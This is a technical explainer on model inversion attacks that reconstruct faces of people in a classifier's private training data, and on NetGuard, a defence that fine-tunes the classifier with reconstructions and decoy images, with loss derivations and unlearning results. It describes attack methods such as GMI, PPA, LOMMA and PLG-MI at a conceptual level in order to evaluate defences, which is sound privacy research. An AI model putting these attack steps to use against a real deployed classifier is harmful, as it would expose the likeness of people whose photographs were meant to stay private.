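# Fine-tuning a classifier to mislead model inversion attacks, and what it costs in accuracy

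## How model inversion reconstructs a person from a classifier

A model inversion attack uses a trained classifier to reconstruct what a person in its private training data looks like. Suppose a company trains a face classifier on photographs of its employees, with one label per person, and installs the model in its door locks but keeps the photographs on a server. An attacker who copies the model from a lock can pick a label and search through artificial faces for one that the classifier assigns to that label with near certainty. The result is a portrait of an employee the attacker has never seen. It reveals what the classifier learned about that employee's face in order to distinguish it from the others, so the attacker does not need to find a stored photograph inside the model.

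Model inversion differs from membership inference, which shares the abbreviation MIA. *Model Inversion Attacks*, a survey by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), explains that a membership inference attacker already holds a record and tries only to determine whether the training set contained it. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs*, a survey by Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), traces model inversion back to 2014, when researchers recovered patients' genetic markers from a linear model for dosing the drug warfarin. A year later, researchers reconstructed faces from shallow networks, but only as blurry grey images. Convincing colour portraits from deep networks came at the end of the decade. Most experiments since then use photographs of celebrities as the "private" data, chiefly from CelebA (about 200,000 images of 10,177 people) and FaceScrub (about 100,000 images of 530 people).

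### Logits, softmax and confidence

A classifier turns an image into a list of raw scores called logits, one per label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, a lock that recognises only Anna, Ben and Carla might produce the logits 4, 2 and 1 for a photograph of Anna. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The first of these is the classifier's confidence in the label "Anna".

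Training measures the error in these confidences with the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence in the correct label. For Anna's photograph the loss is 0.17. If the same logits had come from a photograph of Carla, the loss would be 3.17. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and adjust the image to lower the same loss.

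Two properties of cross-entropy matter to attackers. First, its slope with respect to the logits is the vector of confidences minus the correct answer, here (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042), and this shrinks as confidence in the correct answer grows. Once Anna's logit reaches 10, her confidence is 0.9995, every slope is below 0.0005 in magnitude, and a search that follows the slope has almost stopped. Second, confidence depends on how the logits compare with each other. The logits 4, 0 and −1 give Anna a confidence of 0.976 although her own logit is still 4, because the image has become less like Ben and Carla.

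### The search

The obvious attack starts from a random image and changes its pixels until the classifier's confidence in the chosen label is high. This fails on deep networks because they give a person's label to far more images than actually show that person. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) tried this attack on three deep face classifiers. The target classifier, meaning the model under attack, accepted the resulting images as the chosen person, but a separate face classifier recognised none of them, and to the eye they were meaningless patterns.

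Their remedy was to search only among faces. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns a vector of numbers into an image, and a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. The attacker trains the pair on public data, such as face photographs from the internet, that need not include anyone from the private set. After that the attacker no longer touches pixels and instead looks for the best input to the generator:

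$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; \big[ -\log P(y \mid G(w)) + \lambda R(w) \big]$$

Here $w$ is the generator's input, $G(w)$ the face it produces, and $P(y \mid G(w))$ the target classifier's confidence that this face has the label $y$. The logarithmic term, called the identity loss, is the cross-entropy from before. It moves the search toward faces that the classifier classifies as the chosen person. $R$ penalizes unrealistic images, usually by penalizing low discriminator scores, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

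The attacker draws a random $w$, generates the face and computes the loss. The attacker then works backwards through the classifier and the generator to find how a small change in each entry of $w$ would alter the loss, adjusts $w$ slightly to lower it, and repeats from the new $w$. Zhang and colleagues took 1,500 steps from each of five random starts, weighted the identity loss a hundred times as heavily as the realism penalty, and kept the result with the lowest identity loss. The separate classifier identified between 28% and 46% of their reconstructions as the right person, depending on the network under attack. A control that built realistic faces from the public data alone scored zero, so the likeness came from the classifier under attack.

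Model inversion usually produces a likeness of a person rather than a copy of any one photograph. In *Plug & Play Attacks*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) describe the goal as recovering the features that characterise a person. They note that this is limited by what the classifier has learned, since it needs only enough to distinguish that person from everyone else in the set and may never learn their other features.

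*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes current attacks as optimising a GAN's input to maximise the classifier's confidence. However, Zhou and colleagues list a growing number of attacks that replace the GAN with a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step.

### What the attacker can see

Following the slope back to $w$ requires access to the model's weights, which researchers call white-box access. Struppek and colleagues mention leaks, hacks and malicious cloud providers as ways an attacker could get it, and many platforms let anyone download whole models. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and read the model's confidence scores. With label-only access, the attacker sees only the top-scoring label for each image.

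The attack is still possible with less access to the classifier, but it is slower and less direct. If the classifier returns confidence scores, an attacker can use a genetic algorithm that keeps the highest-scoring vectors, crosses and mutates them, and repeats. If it returns only labels, an attacker can sample points on a small sphere around the current vector, see which ones produce a face with the wrong label, and move away from those, toward the middle of the chosen person's region.

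Withholding a classifier's confidence scores and returning only labels gives limited protection against model inversion. In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023) generate many artificial faces, label them with the target classifier, and train a substitute classifier on those labels. They then run an ordinary white-box attack on the substitute. This works because faces that get high confidence from the substitute tend to get high confidence from the target too. The method beat the previous label-only attack by more than 15% on every benchmark they tried.

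### Five attacks

Research on defences returns again and again to the same handful of white-box attacks.

**GMI**, short for generative model inversion, is the attack by Zhang and colleagues described above. It is now the weakest of the five.

**KED-MI**, described by Chen, Kahla and colleagues in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, uses the target classifier to help train the GAN. The classifier assigns confidences to the public photographs, and the discriminator is trained to reproduce these as well as detect fakes. This steers the generator toward features that the classifier relies on. The attack also searches for a distribution of suitable vectors for each person instead of a single vector. Against a strong CelebA face classifier, it raised the share of recognised reconstructions from GMI's 31% to 81%.

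**PPA**, the Plug & Play attack, replaces the custom GAN with a ready-made StyleGAN2 generator, which produces sharp, high-resolution faces. Struppek and colleagues search an intermediate vector inside the generator, where features are easier to adjust separately. They drop the realism penalty because it pulls reconstructions toward the public photographs, and they replace cross-entropy with a Poincaré loss, a distance from hyperbolic geometry whose slope does not fade as confidence nears 1. They also crop and resize the faces at random, both during the search and afterwards, and keep the 50 candidates per person whose confidence stays highest. This final selection removes many false matches, including some images whose confidence falls from near 1 to almost 0 after a random crop.

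**LOMMA**, introduced by Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues in *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (2023), is an add-on that changes other attacks in two ways. First, it maximises the chosen person's logit directly, instead of the classifier's confidence, which also depends on everyone else's logits. It also restrains the size of the network's internal features. The search therefore cannot succeed merely by producing an image that looks unlike everyone else. Second, it trains several imitations of the target classifier on public data and requires a reconstruction to score well on all of them at once. This is meant to reduce reconstructions that work only on the target. In one KED-MI experiment, 26.7% of reconstructions were classified as the chosen person by the target but not by a second network. With both changes, KED-MI's success rate rose from 81% to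 93% on one CelebA classifier, and GMI's rose from 27% to 82%.

In *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues present **PLG-MI**, which sorts public photographs by private label before training a generator. For each label, it selects the public faces to which the target classifier gives the highest confidence. The generator takes the label as an extra input, so the search for one person covers only faces that already look somewhat like that person. The max-margin loss subtracts the chosen logit from the largest of the others, so its slope stays at 1 however confident the classifier becomes. On CelebA, the attack reached 97% to 100% accuracy.

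These figures depend heavily on how closely the public photographs match the private ones. Struppek and colleagues attacked a FaceScrub classifier with generators trained on FFHQ, a set of portraits that show hair and background. PPA scored 88% and GMI 13%, while KED-MI, which was strong in its own tests, scored under 6%. KED-MI succeeds so rarely under those conditions that a defence against it prevents very little.

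### How researchers score an attack

Test accuracy is the share of real held-out photographs that the target classifier labels correctly. A defender wants to keep it high because it measures how useful the model is to its owner. The other measures concern the reconstructions.

The percentages quoted so far are attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a separate evaluation classifier assigns to the attacked person. Researchers train this classifier on the same private photographs as the target classifier, normally with a different architecture, and use it in place of a human judge. It has to be a different network because, as the pixel search shows, the target classifier can assign a reconstruction to the attacked person even when the image resembles nobody. Attack accuracy also depends on which evaluator is used. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks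 Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, got different scores for the same images from a different evaluator.

Researchers measure nearest-neighbour distance, often called KNN distance, using the evaluation classifier's internal features, which are the numbers in the layer just before the logits. For each reconstruction, they find the closest genuine training photograph of the attacked person in that feature space, then report the average distance over all reconstructions. The scale depends entirely on the evaluator, so the values of around 2,000 that Zhang and colleagues report can't be compared with the values of around 120 that Struppek and colleagues report.

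FaceNet distance works the same way but uses features from a network built to compare faces. *FaceNet* (2015) trains the network to map each face to 128 numbers so that the squared distance between two faces reflects how alike they are, even when pose and lighting differ. Because everyone can use the same pre-trained network, FaceNet distances are easier to compare across papers than nearest-neighbour distances.

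The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, comes from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), where it served to judge the quality of generated images. It compares two whole sets of images, here the reconstructions and the private photographs. A general-purpose image network, Inception, supplies features for both sets, and the FID combines the gap between their means $\mu$ with the mismatch between their covariances $\Sigma$:

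$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

FID is a weak indicator of whose face a reconstruction shows. When Struppek and colleagues put a realism penalty back into PPA, FID improved slightly, from 46.3 to 45.6, while attack accuracy fell from 94% to 79%. Chen and colleagues compute FID only on reconstructions that the evaluation classifier has already accepted, so their values can't be compared with those from papers that use every image.

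The table gives the direction that means better privacy, with the values that Struppek and colleagues obtained against an undefended FaceScrub classifier.

| Measure | Better privacy | PPA, no defence |
|---|---|---|
| Attack accuracy | Lower | 93.95% (guessing: about 0.2%) |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Higher | 119.79 |
| FaceNet distance | Higher | 0.72 (baseline for the genuine photographs: 0.63) |
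| FID | Higher | 46.30 |

### Two aims for a defence

A defender wants to make reconstructions worse without lowering test accuracy, but Zhou and colleagues warn that these goals trade off against each other. Some defences leave the model unchanged and blur or perturb its outputs, which doesn't help if the attacker has the weights and can skip that step. The alternative is to change the training, which the defender can do with either of two quite different aims.

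One defence is to make the classifier retain less about each face, for instance by penalising statistical dependence between the photographs and the network's internal features. But the classifier needs some of that information to classify accurately. Zhang and colleagues formalised this conflict in a theorem. They define the predictive power of a person's sensitive features under a model as the average increase in the logarithm of the model's confidence in the correct label when it is given those features. If the features have at least as much predictive power under one model as under another for every label, an attacker's best estimate of them from the first model is at least as close to the truth as the best estimate from the second. Their experiments were mostly consistent with this, as larger training sets and better training techniques made classifiers both more predictive and easier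 to invert.

The other aim is to send the attacker's search to the wrong image. The classifier still recognises the protected identity, the person whose appearance the defender wants to hide, in genuine photographs. But the defender trains it to be less confident in the kind of face an attack produces for that person, or to assign that person's label with high confidence to decoys, which are images unrelated to them. The attacker's objective is then lowest at someone else's face, or at a face that belongs to no real person.

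The theorem does not rule this out. It concerns faces from the population the classifier was built to recognise, and it assumes the attacker knows that population well. A generator also produces endless faces that belong to no one in the training set, and the classifier's confidence in those can change without affecting its test accuracy. But the classifier's weights still contain what it learned about the protected identity, and Smith and colleagues found that simple changes to the attack raised leakage most for the defences with the strongest reported privacy.

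## Fine-tuning on reconstructions and decoy images

NetGuard is a defence that trains a finished face classifier a little further, so that an attacker searching for one person's face ends up with somebody else's. Gong, Wang and colleagues designed it in *NetGuard* (2023) for companies that sell access to their classifiers through web interfaces. Unlike defences that alter only a classifier's outputs, NetGuard changes the weights, so anyone who copies the model also copies the defence. A journal version, *A GAN-Based Defense Framework Against Model Inversion Attacks*, also came out in 2023. Zhou and colleagues call the method NetGuard in one version of their survey and GAN-ID in another.

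Liu and Chen (2024), in *Trap-MID*, a paper on a later defence, describe the procedure, which comes down to four steps:

1. Train an extra classifier on public photographs of other people.
2. Run a shadow attack, meaning an inversion attack by the defender, on the target classifier. This gives reconstructions of the protected identity.
3. Run a shadow attack on the extra classifier. This gives reconstructions of a public person, which will serve as decoys.
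4. Fine-tune the target classifier, raising its loss on the reconstructions of the protected identity and lowering its loss on the decoys when they carry the protected identity's label.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a network that already works. A Chinese patent, *A Deep Neural Network Model Inversion attack defense method and device*, describes a similar sequence in which a GAN produces fake samples and the owner then fine-tunes the model on them while keeping it effective at its task.

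### Making the two sets of images

Suppose the company with the door lock wants to protect Anna. It downloads a public dataset with many photographs of each of several hundred well-known people and trains a second classifier to tell them apart. It picks one of them, Dora, as the person an attacker should find instead of Anna.

The company then attacks its own lock, searching for Anna's face as an outside attacker would. One reconstruction is too little to train on, so the company repeats the search from many random starts and keeps, say, a hundred faces. If the attack works, these faces resemble Anna about as closely as a real attacker's would.

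Running the same search on the second classifier for the label "Dora" produces a hundred faces that resemble Dora. The company relabels all of them "Anna" to make the decoys. Liu and Chen call Dora's class the confounding class.

The company generates faces of both women even though it has real photographs of them. It can't train the classifier to reject Anna's real photographs, because the lock has to open for them. It probably uses generated faces of Dora because an attacker's search covers only faces that a generator can produce. A real photograph of Dora, with its own lighting and background, may lie outside that range, so a classifier trained to accept such photographs as Anna might still have no decoy that the search could reach. Faces from a shadow attack come from a generator, so the search can reach them, at least if the attacker's generator is similar.

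Dora should also look quite unlike Anna. Liu and Chen point out that a classifier has to learn features such as gender, hairstyle and facial proportions to recognise people. If Dora shares Anna's sex, age and hair colour, an attacker who recovers Dora's face still learns those three facts about Anna.

### Four terms in one loss

Liu and Chen describe the fine-tuning in words. Written as a formula, with a term for ordinary training and another for continual learning, their description becomes:

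$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{genuine}}(\theta) - \alpha\, L_{\text{recon}}(\theta) + \beta\, L_{\text{decoy}}(\theta) + \omega\, L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the classifier's weights, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\omega$ are positive numbers that set how much each term counts. The four-term formula above puts a prose description into symbols. Zhou and colleagues print a three-term formula, $-\alpha L_{\text{private}} + \beta L_{\text{public}} + \omega L_{\text{cont}}$, in which only the continual learning loss keeps the classifier good at its main task. The four-term version uses $L_{\text{genuine}}$ and $L_{\text{forget}}$ for this instead, which makes it easier to see what each part does.

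**The genuine loss**, $L_{\text{genuine}}$, is the average cross-entropy on the private photographs of Anna, Ben and Carla with their correct labels, as in the original training. Without it, the classifier could most easily lower its confidence in the reconstructions of Anna by no longer applying her label to anyone who looks like her, and the lock would then reject Anna herself.

**The reconstruction loss**, $L_{\text{recon}}$, is the average cross-entropy on the shadow reconstructions of Anna, scored against the label "Anna". It has a minus sign in the total loss, so training pushes it up. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a poorly chosen $\alpha$ lets this term outweigh the others.

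Lowering the classifier's confidence in "Anna" has a side effect that the formula doesn't control. A classifier's confidences always add up to 1, so the confidence removed from "Anna" has to go to Ben or Carla. If most of it goes to Ben, a later attack on Ben's label could produce a face like Anna's, exposing her likeness under the wrong name.

**The decoy loss**, $L_{\text{decoy}}$, is the average cross-entropy on the Dora-like faces, again scored against the label "Anna". Its sign is positive, so this is ordinary training on deliberately wrong labels. It draws the attacker's search toward Dora-like faces. With the reconstruction loss alone, the search would still look for the best remaining face for the label, which could easily be a slightly different likeness of Anna.

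**The forgetting penalty**, $L_{\text{forget}}$, comes from continual learning, a family of techniques for teaching a network something new without losing what it already does well. One common technique penalises the squared change in each weight, most heavily for the weights that mattered most to the old task. Another penalises differences between the fine-tuned network's confidences on old images and the original network's. Zhou and colleagues represent the penalty by a single symbol, and either technique would fit their description.

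The genuine loss covers only photographs in the training set, and a large network can keep classifying those correctly while it gets worse on new ones. The penalty reduces this risk by keeping the fine-tuned classifier close to one whose test accuracy the company has already measured.

Some invented numbers show how the terms trade off. Each confidence in the table is for the label "Anna", before and after fine-tuning.

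| Image | Confidence before | Loss before | Confidence after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine photograph of Anna | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Reconstruction of Anna | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Decoy made from Dora | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

With $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and the forgetting penalty left out, the total is 0.17 − 0.02 + 1.61 = 1.76 before fine-tuning and 0.22 − 3.00 + 0.03 = −2.75 afterwards. The total fell by 4.51 even though the classifier became slightly worse on Anna's real photograph. Training therefore moves in this direction unless the forgetting penalty, multiplied by $\omega$, adds more than 4.51.

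### Where the attacker's search ends

The losses for the reconstruction and the decoy are also the identity loss that a standard attack minimizes. Before fine-tuning, when an attacker searches for Anna, the loss is 0.02 at a face like hers and 1.61 at a face like Dora's, so the search returns a face like Anna's. After fine-tuning, the losses are 3.00 and 0.03, so it returns a face like Dora's.

A penalty for unrealistic images doesn't help the attacker, because the decoys come from a generator trained on real faces and look as natural as any other candidate. The attacker ends up with a clear portrait of the wrong woman and a confidence score of 0.97, and can't tell from either that something is wrong.

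The genuine loss rewards the classifier for recognising Anna in photographs, but the reconstruction loss rewards it for failing to recognise her in generated images that resemble her. If a shadow reconstruction were a perfect copy of a photograph, the classifier could not satisfy both losses. NetGuard therefore depends on some difference between reconstructions and photographs that the classifier can detect.

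That difference could be shallow, such as the faint texture a particular generator leaves in its images. A classifier could then reach a low total by treating a face like Anna's as Anna when it comes from a camera and as someone else when it comes from that generator. An attacker who uses a different generator, or who repeats the search on the fine-tuned model, might find a likeness that no shadow attack produced. So the choice of shadow attack matters a great deal, and defenders have to make it without knowing which attack they will face.

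### Results on three face datasets

Gong and colleagues tested NetGuard on CelebA, VGG-Face and VGGFace2. The VGG sets are much larger than CelebA. Zhou and colleagues list about 2.6 million images of 2,622 people for VGG-Face and 3.31 million images of 9,131 people for VGGFace2. Gong and colleagues found NetGuard superior to existing defences against four attacks, and they say its fake samples mislead an attacker without degrading the classifier's performance. The journal version repeats the comparison with the same four attacks and also reports that protection remains high in black-box scenarios.

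One of the four attacks is KED-MI, which both papers call DMI. A good result against it is evidence for NetGuard only if the attacker's public photographs were similar enough to the private ones for the attack to work without the defense.

Another attack, MIRROR, is probably the most telling test, since both NetGuard papers single it out as one that earlier defences fail to stop. An, Tao and colleagues built it on StyleGAN, a generator that breaks an image down into styles at different levels of detail.

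The attack labeled Privacy dates from 2014, before anyone had inverted a deep face classifier, so protecting against it adds little to the case for NetGuard.

Alignment suits the web setting best. *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (Yang, Chang and Liang, 2019) trains a second network to run the classifier backwards. The attacker sends public face images to the target classifier, records the confidences it returns for each one, and trains the second network to turn those confidences back into the image. The attacker can then feed in a list of confidences with nearly all the weight on "Anna" and get a face in a single pass, without a search.

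Decoys could also mislead this attack. If the target classifier gives Dora-like public faces a high confidence for "Anna", the second network learns to associate a strong "Anna" score with a face like Dora's. This only works if the attacker's public images include some that resemble Dora. But it means the idea behind NetGuard isn't limited to attacks that follow the slope of the loss, which makes the black-box result more believable.

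The choice of competing defences also affects how informative the comparison is. Gong and colleagues name two, differential privacy and a method called Ad-mi. Differential privacy adds calibrated noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular record was in the training set. Zhou and colleagues note that this doesn't hide what the data look like overall, which is what an inversion attack recovers, and Liu and Chen describe it as ineffective against inversion at any noise level that leaves the model useful. Beating it is therefore weak evidence that NetGuard works well. Ad-mi is probably the defence by Wen and colleagues that Zhou and colleagues describe, which adds carefully chosen noise to the confidences while keeping the top label the same. That defence loses no accuracy, so NetGuard could only beat it on protection.

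The claim about accuracy also relies on test accuracy averaged over everyone, which can hide errors on the one person NetGuard protects. Liu and Chen's CelebA experiments use 1,000 identities. With that many identities and about the same number of test photographs for each, failing to recognise Anna in all of hers would lower test accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. To find out whether NetGuard has harmed the classifier, a defender should check accuracy on the protected identity separately.

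The four attacks do not include LOMMA and PLG-MI, which reach the highest attack accuracies on CelebA of the attacks described earlier. It is hard to guess how NetGuard would do against them. When PLG-MI sorts its public photographs by label, a NetGuard classifier might well put faces like Dora's under "Anna", and the decoy would then shape the attacker's generator from the start. Against LOMMA, which works on the logit, the reconstruction loss can fall short, because a classifier can reduce its confidence in "Anna" by raising Ben's logit without lowering Anna's. More generally, *Rank Matters* (2024) describes defences as lagging behind attacks and struggling to combine accuracy with protection against newer ones.

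### What it takes to use NetGuard

NetGuard's extra classifier has to recognise individual people, so the defender needs public photographs labelled by identity, with several of each person. An attacker can train a generator on any large collection of faces, without labels. Attackers often use the portrait set FFHQ for this, but it is unsuitable for NetGuard's classifier because it has only one image per class. Zhou and colleagues list it as 70,000 images in 70,000 classes.

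The shadow attacks take a lot of computation. GMI, one of the simpler attacks, takes 1,500 steps from each random start, and every step runs an image forwards and backwards through both the generator and the classifier. A hundred reconstructions each of Anna and Dora take 300,000 steps. Liu and Chen's CelebA set contains 30,029 private images, so the classifier's share of this is about as much computation as training it on the whole set ten times. Training the generator takes further computation, and an attack like KED-MI, which uses the classifier under attack to train its GAN, needs a separate GAN for each of the two classifiers.

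All of this protects a single person. Liu and Chen list the restriction to one class among NetGuard's main weaknesses, as do Zhou and colleagues. Ben and Carla are as exposed as they were before, and protecting them would take new reconstructions, new decoys and more terms in the loss. At the same rate, the shadow attacks alone for 1,000 identities would take about as much computation as 10,000 passes through the private images. The extra classifier is the only large part of the work that the defender could reuse for everybody. NetGuard suits a company with a few people at special risk better than one that owes the same protection to everyone in its training data.

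Liu and Chen also warn that the classifier may confidently mistake an unrelated member of the public for the protected person. In this example, Dora could open Anna's door.

Liu and Chen left NetGuard out of their 2024 comparison of defences, partly because it protects only certain classes and partly because its code and trained models were unavailable. Their tests covered GMI, KED-MI, LOMMA and PLG-MI, so including NetGuard would have filled the largest gap in the evidence for it. Without the code, anyone who wants to use the method has to rebuild it from the papers and find values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\omega$ that suit their own classifier.

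## Choosing the loss terms so that accuracy holds

In NetGuard's formula, the genuine loss raises the classifier's confidence in "Anna" for her photographs, while the reconstruction loss lowers it for reconstructions of her. A good reconstruction has her face shape, her colouring and whatever else the classifier uses to recognise her, so lowering confidence for that image tends to lower it for her photographs too. A better shadow attack makes this worse. *Membership Model Inversion Attacks for Deep Networks* (2019) had already noted that a defence must protect every representative image of a class, because inversion does not target any single photograph, and that this could be hard to do without harming accuracy.

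### Why the terms conflict

The network's last layer computes Anna's logit as $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the image's list of features and $w$ is the list of weights for her label. A training step that lowers this logit for a reconstruction with features $h_r$ subtracts a small multiple of $h_r$ from $w$. This also lowers the logit of a genuine photograph with features $h_g$, in proportion to $h_r \cdot h_g$. If $h_r$ and $h_g$ both have norm 1 and their dot product is 0.9, the photograph's logit falls 90% as much as the reconstruction's.

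Suppose the photograph of Anna has logits 4, 2 and 1, and a reconstruction has a confidence of 0.98. Lowering the reconstruction's logit for Anna by 2 lowers the photograph's by 1.8. If the other logits don't change, the reconstruction's confidence drops only to 0.87, while the photograph's drops from 0.84 to 0.47. The photograph's confidence drops more because its logit for Anna was closer to its logit for Ben to begin with.

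The earlier layers offer a way out, since they can learn to give reconstructions and photographs different features. Whether they do so depends on all the weights together. One small step of size $\eta$ on the reconstruction term changes the genuine loss by roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{genuine}} \approx \eta\,\alpha\, \nabla L_{\text{genuine}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{recon}}$$

where $\nabla$ denotes a loss's gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to every weight. A positive product means that the step does harm. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves a stricter version: along any direction where the two objectives' gradients conflict strongly enough, a step that helps one objective must hurt the other.

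That result comes from machine unlearning, the study of how to make a trained model forget part of its training data. Unlearning methods often raise the loss on a "forget" set and hold it down on a "retain" set, so findings about them apply fairly well to reconstructions and photographs. Classifiers don't separate these two kinds of image by default. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that the distributions of a classifier's top confidences on inverted and real images of the same class matched closely, even though people could not recognise the inverted images.

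An inequality in *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) shows how bad the conflict could get. If a classifier is tested on $n$ images drawn at random from a population, the chance that its accuracy on them differs from its accuracy on the whole population by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. Suppose the reconstructions were so good that they amounted to random draws from Anna's photographs. If the classifier still recognised her in a fifth of those photographs, it would have less than a 0.1% chance of rejecting all of a hundred new reconstructions.

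Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, measured what happens when the two sets are merely similar. They trained a network to sort small images into 20 broad categories, then made it stop recognising aquarium fish as "fish", though it was still supposed to recognise four other kinds. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Everything else |
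|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 90.00% | 80.00% | 85.33% |
| Gradient ascent (maximising cross-entropy) | 56.00% | 59.00% | 80.57% |
| DELETE | 0.67% | 2.83% | 82.09% |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 2.33% | 78.17% | 81.10% |

DELETE, an earlier unlearning method, made the network forget aquarium fish but also nearly all the other fish. The last row shows that a network can forget aquarium fish and still recognize the others, though it loses about four points of accuracy elsewhere. Faces were harder. On CelebA, Cheng and colleagues tried to make a network forget one group of unsmiling women and keep the rest. Their method cut accuracy on the forgotten group from 81% to 25%, but it also lowered accuracy on the others by 15 points. A defender probably faces a harder problem still, because a good reconstruction of Anna looks like Anna, while aquarium fish at least look different from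 other fish.

The loss terms must be weighted so that fine-tuning doesn't erase the protected class, which is an easy way to defeat inversion. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (2020) removed the digit 3 from classifiers of handwritten digits. After one of its removal methods, inversion attacks recovered only dark, jumbled images that hinted at the digit's shape. *Few-Shot Unlearning by Model Inversion* (2022) uses inversion itself to make a classifier forget. It generates stand-ins for the training data, relabels those that resemble the images to forget, and retrains on the result. A decoy defence can use similar steps, but the classifier must still recognise the protected class, just as a face-recognition door lock must still recognise the person whose face is protected.

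### Three ways to push confidence down

NetGuard lowers confidence in the reconstructions by maximising cross-entropy, but other losses do the same job and behave very differently during training. The comparison below is a derivation from the softmax function. Let $p$ be the confidence in "Anna" for a reconstruction and $z$ her logit. A small increase in $z$ changes $p$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, and the chain rule gives the rest:

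- Maximising cross-entropy means minimising $\log p$. Its slope with respect to $z$ is $\frac{1}{p}\,p(1-p) = 1-p$.
- Minimising $-\log(1-p)$ treats "not Anna" as the correct answer. Its slope is $\frac{1}{1-p}\,p(1-p) = p$.
- Training towards a uniform output means minimising $-\frac{1}{C}\sum_k \log p_k$, the cross-entropy against equal confidence in all $C$ labels. Its slope is $p - \frac{1}{C}$.

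With 1,000 labels, the slopes come to:

| Loss on the reconstruction | Slope | At $p = 0.99$ | At $p = 0.01$ | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log p$ | $1-p$ | 0.01 | 0.99 | None |
| $-\log(1-p)$ | $p$ | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Uniform output | $p - 1/C$ | 0.989 | 0.009 | $\log C = 6.91$ |

Maximising cross-entropy gives a small gradient while the classifier's confidence is high, which is when the defender most needs a large one, and a large gradient once the confidence is already low. Suppose training moves only Anna's logit, by 0.1 times the slope at each step. Lowering the confidence from 0.99 to 0.5 takes about 1,000 steps, and lowering it from there to 0.01 takes fewer than 60. After the first 500 steps the confidence is still 0.98, and a defender who sees this and raises $\alpha$ will overshoot badly. With $-\log(1-p)$, the confidence reaches 0.5 in fewer than 60 steps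 and then takes about 1,000 more to reach 0.01.

The loss's lack of a lower limit matters just as much. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that language models trained only to maximise cross-entropy on unwanted text soon lost their other abilities and produced gibberish. They attribute this to a slope that stays near 1 however low $p$ goes. *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* (2024) instead attributes the instability to the slope with respect to $p$, which is $-1/p$ for cross-entropy and explodes near zero. The softmax cancels that explosion at the logit, but *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that the weights and gradients of a feedforward network can still grow without bound under this kind of training.

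A loss on retained data can keep the process stable. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) reports that maximising cross-entropy alone ruined a language model within tens of steps, but training stabilised when a retain loss was added. In NetGuard's formula, the genuine loss has this role, but it works only as long as reconstructions and photographs share features. If the classifier learns to tell generated images from photographs by some faint texture, the genuine loss no longer counteracts $-\alpha L_{\text{recon}}$, which can then fall indefinitely.

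Zhang, Lin and colleagues propose a loss with a lower limit. With its adjustable constant set to 1, the loss is $2\log(1 + p/p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the original model's confidence. Its slope with respect to the logit is $2(1-p)\,p/(p+p_0)$. For $p_0 = 0.99$, the slope is 0.01 at the start, 0.34 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.02 at $p = 0.01$. The small slope near $p = 0$ prevents the runaway, but the slope is also small near $p = 1$, so training still starts slowly. The loss therefore suits reconstructions poorly, because an attack selects them for confidence near 1.

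The three losses also differ in which labels gain the confidence that Anna's label loses. Under $\log p$ and $-\log(1-p)$, the other logits rise in proportion to the confidence their labels already have. If a reconstruction scores 0.98 for Anna and 0.015 for Ben, Ben's logit gets three quarters of the total increase, so her likeness could end up under his label. Training towards a uniform output lowers the confidence of every label above $1/C$, including Ben's, and raises that of every label below it. This makes it the safest of the three for everyone else in the training set, but it also changes many more outputs.

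Training doesn't have to push any of these losses to its limit. A reconstruction with a confidence of 0.5 has an identity loss of 0.69, far worse for the attacker than a decoy's 0.03. It is sensible to lower the confidence somewhat further, because an attacker's search can get stuck at a face like Anna's even when a better-scoring decoy exists. But going from 0.05 to 0.001 adds little protection and keeps lowering the classifier's confidence on her photographs. *BLADE* (2026), a method for language models, avoids this kind of excess by using a loss whose slope is exactly zero once the output is uncertain enough. A defender can get the same effect by leaving a reconstruction out of the loss whenever its confidence is below, say, 0.1.

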